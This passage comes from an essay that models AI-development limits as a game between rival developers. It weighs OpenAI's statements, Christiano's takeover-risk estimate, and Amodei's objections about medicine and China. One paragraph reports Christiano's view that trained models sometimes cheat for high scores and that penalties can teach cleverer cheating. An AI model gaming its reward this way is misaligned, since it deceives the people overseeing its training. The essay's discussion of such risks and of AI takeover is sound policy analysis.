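Rollback would also be harder to enforce than a limit on future models, because companies would have to give up income they already have. If keeping that income doubled the gain from breaking the limit, the penalty would have to double too.

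### OpenAI in 2023 and in 2026

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote for OpenAI in May 2023 that preventing the creation of superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Their reasons were that its potential benefits were tremendous, it was getting cheaper to build every year, and the number of developers was growing rapidly.

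In the game, larger benefits make a limit harder to keep because they increase the gain from breaking it. Lower costs also make it harder to keep, because a developer needs less equipment to break it and is therefore harder to detect. Adding developers creates more chances for somebody to break the limit. If each developer independently has a 98% chance of keeping the limit for a year, the chance that all of them keep it is 94% with three developers and 55% with 30.

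By November 2026, OpenAI had written that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier developer should make the same commitment. It wants shared standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind.

The two statements are partly compatible. The earlier one is about stopping superintelligence everywhere, while the later one is about a few leading developers agreeing on limits that can rise. A few companies with enormous data centres are much easier to watch than everyone with a computer. Even in 2023, OpenAI thought tracking computing power and energy use might make international inspection practical.

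If OpenAI was right about falling costs, though, each year more developers would be able to exceed a limit agreed among today's leaders. This is a serious objection to a permanent limit. A two-year limit would have a better chance of holding while researchers improve oversight and governments prepare for inspections.

### When racing is dangerous for the racer

The scores so far are based on the assumption that a developer gains by breaking the limit. A developer might not gain if breaking the limit could cause a disaster that harms everyone, including the developer.

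Paul Christiano argued in the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance at "something like a coin flip", though he stresses that any such number is subjective. He thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and sometimes cheat to get them, and that penalising the cheating can teach a model to cheat more cleverly. He would probably slow down now, so that security, governance and risk management are ready when developers need to slow down more sharply.

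Suppose that if either developer breaks the limit, there is a 50% chance of a takeover that leaves both with nothing. Breaking the limit alone is then worth 2 on average instead of 4, keeping it alone is worth 0.5, and breaking it together is worth 1. If B keeps the limit, A does better by keeping it too, getting 3 rather than 2. But if B breaks it, A still does better by breaking it, getting 1 rather than 0.5.

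On these numbers, a developer keeps to the limit if it expects its rival to do the same. Inspections could then work even without a large penalty, because they would reassure each developer that the other was complying. This fits OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know what standards other companies follow.

The result depends on how dangerous each developer believes racing to be. If a rival keeps the limit, keeping it too is the better choice only if the chance of disaster is above 25%. At 10%, breaking the limit is worth 3.6, compared with 3 for keeping it. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". A developer with that much trust in its own safety methods has more reason to break a limit than one that is worried about the risks, and everyone bears the consequences if it is wrong.

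Christiano's advice to slow down early also makes sense in this model. If AI research speeds up as he expects, the gain from breaking a limit will grow, so governments would do better to set up inspections and penalties beforehand. Some of that work can begin even if his estimate of the risk is much too high.

### What a limit would give up

Amodei objects to stopping partly because of the medical progress AI might bring. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes him as saying that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. A delay of a few years can determine whether people in his father's position live or die.

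This objection is about whether a limit is worth having at all. If a world where everyone keeps the limit were worth less than 2 to the developers and everyone else, because it gave up better medicine and science, nobody should want the limit, even if it were easy to enforce.

How much people would lose depends on the kind of limit and how long it lasts. Rodriguez argues that existing models could still transform science and medicine, so a freeze might leave many of the benefits available. People would lose more under the unaided limit, because it would restrict some of those models too. It wouldn't rule out all AI-designed medicines, though. Researchers can test a drug in clinical trials without understanding how a model found it, so a specialised system that can do little besides propose drugs might stay within the limit. A general system that proposes equally good drugs might not, because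 people would also have to be able to oversee everything else it can do.

Amodei's other main objection is that stopping could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Trump has also cited the risk of China catching up in arguing for lighter rules. The worry is that a side that keeps the limit alone gets 1 while a less careful rival gets 4. That is a strong reason against an unconditional promise to stop, but it doesn't apply to a limit that both sides keep and can verify. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If Amodei would still refuse, his objection must rest on the benefits of AI or on his belief that companies can build it safely.

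Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. Amodei wants to extend that lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that democracies need the lead for "breathing room". Export controls could give American companies more time to slow down safely, but they could also make it harder to persuade China to slow down, since the *Global Times* already regards calls for restraint as a way to hold China back.
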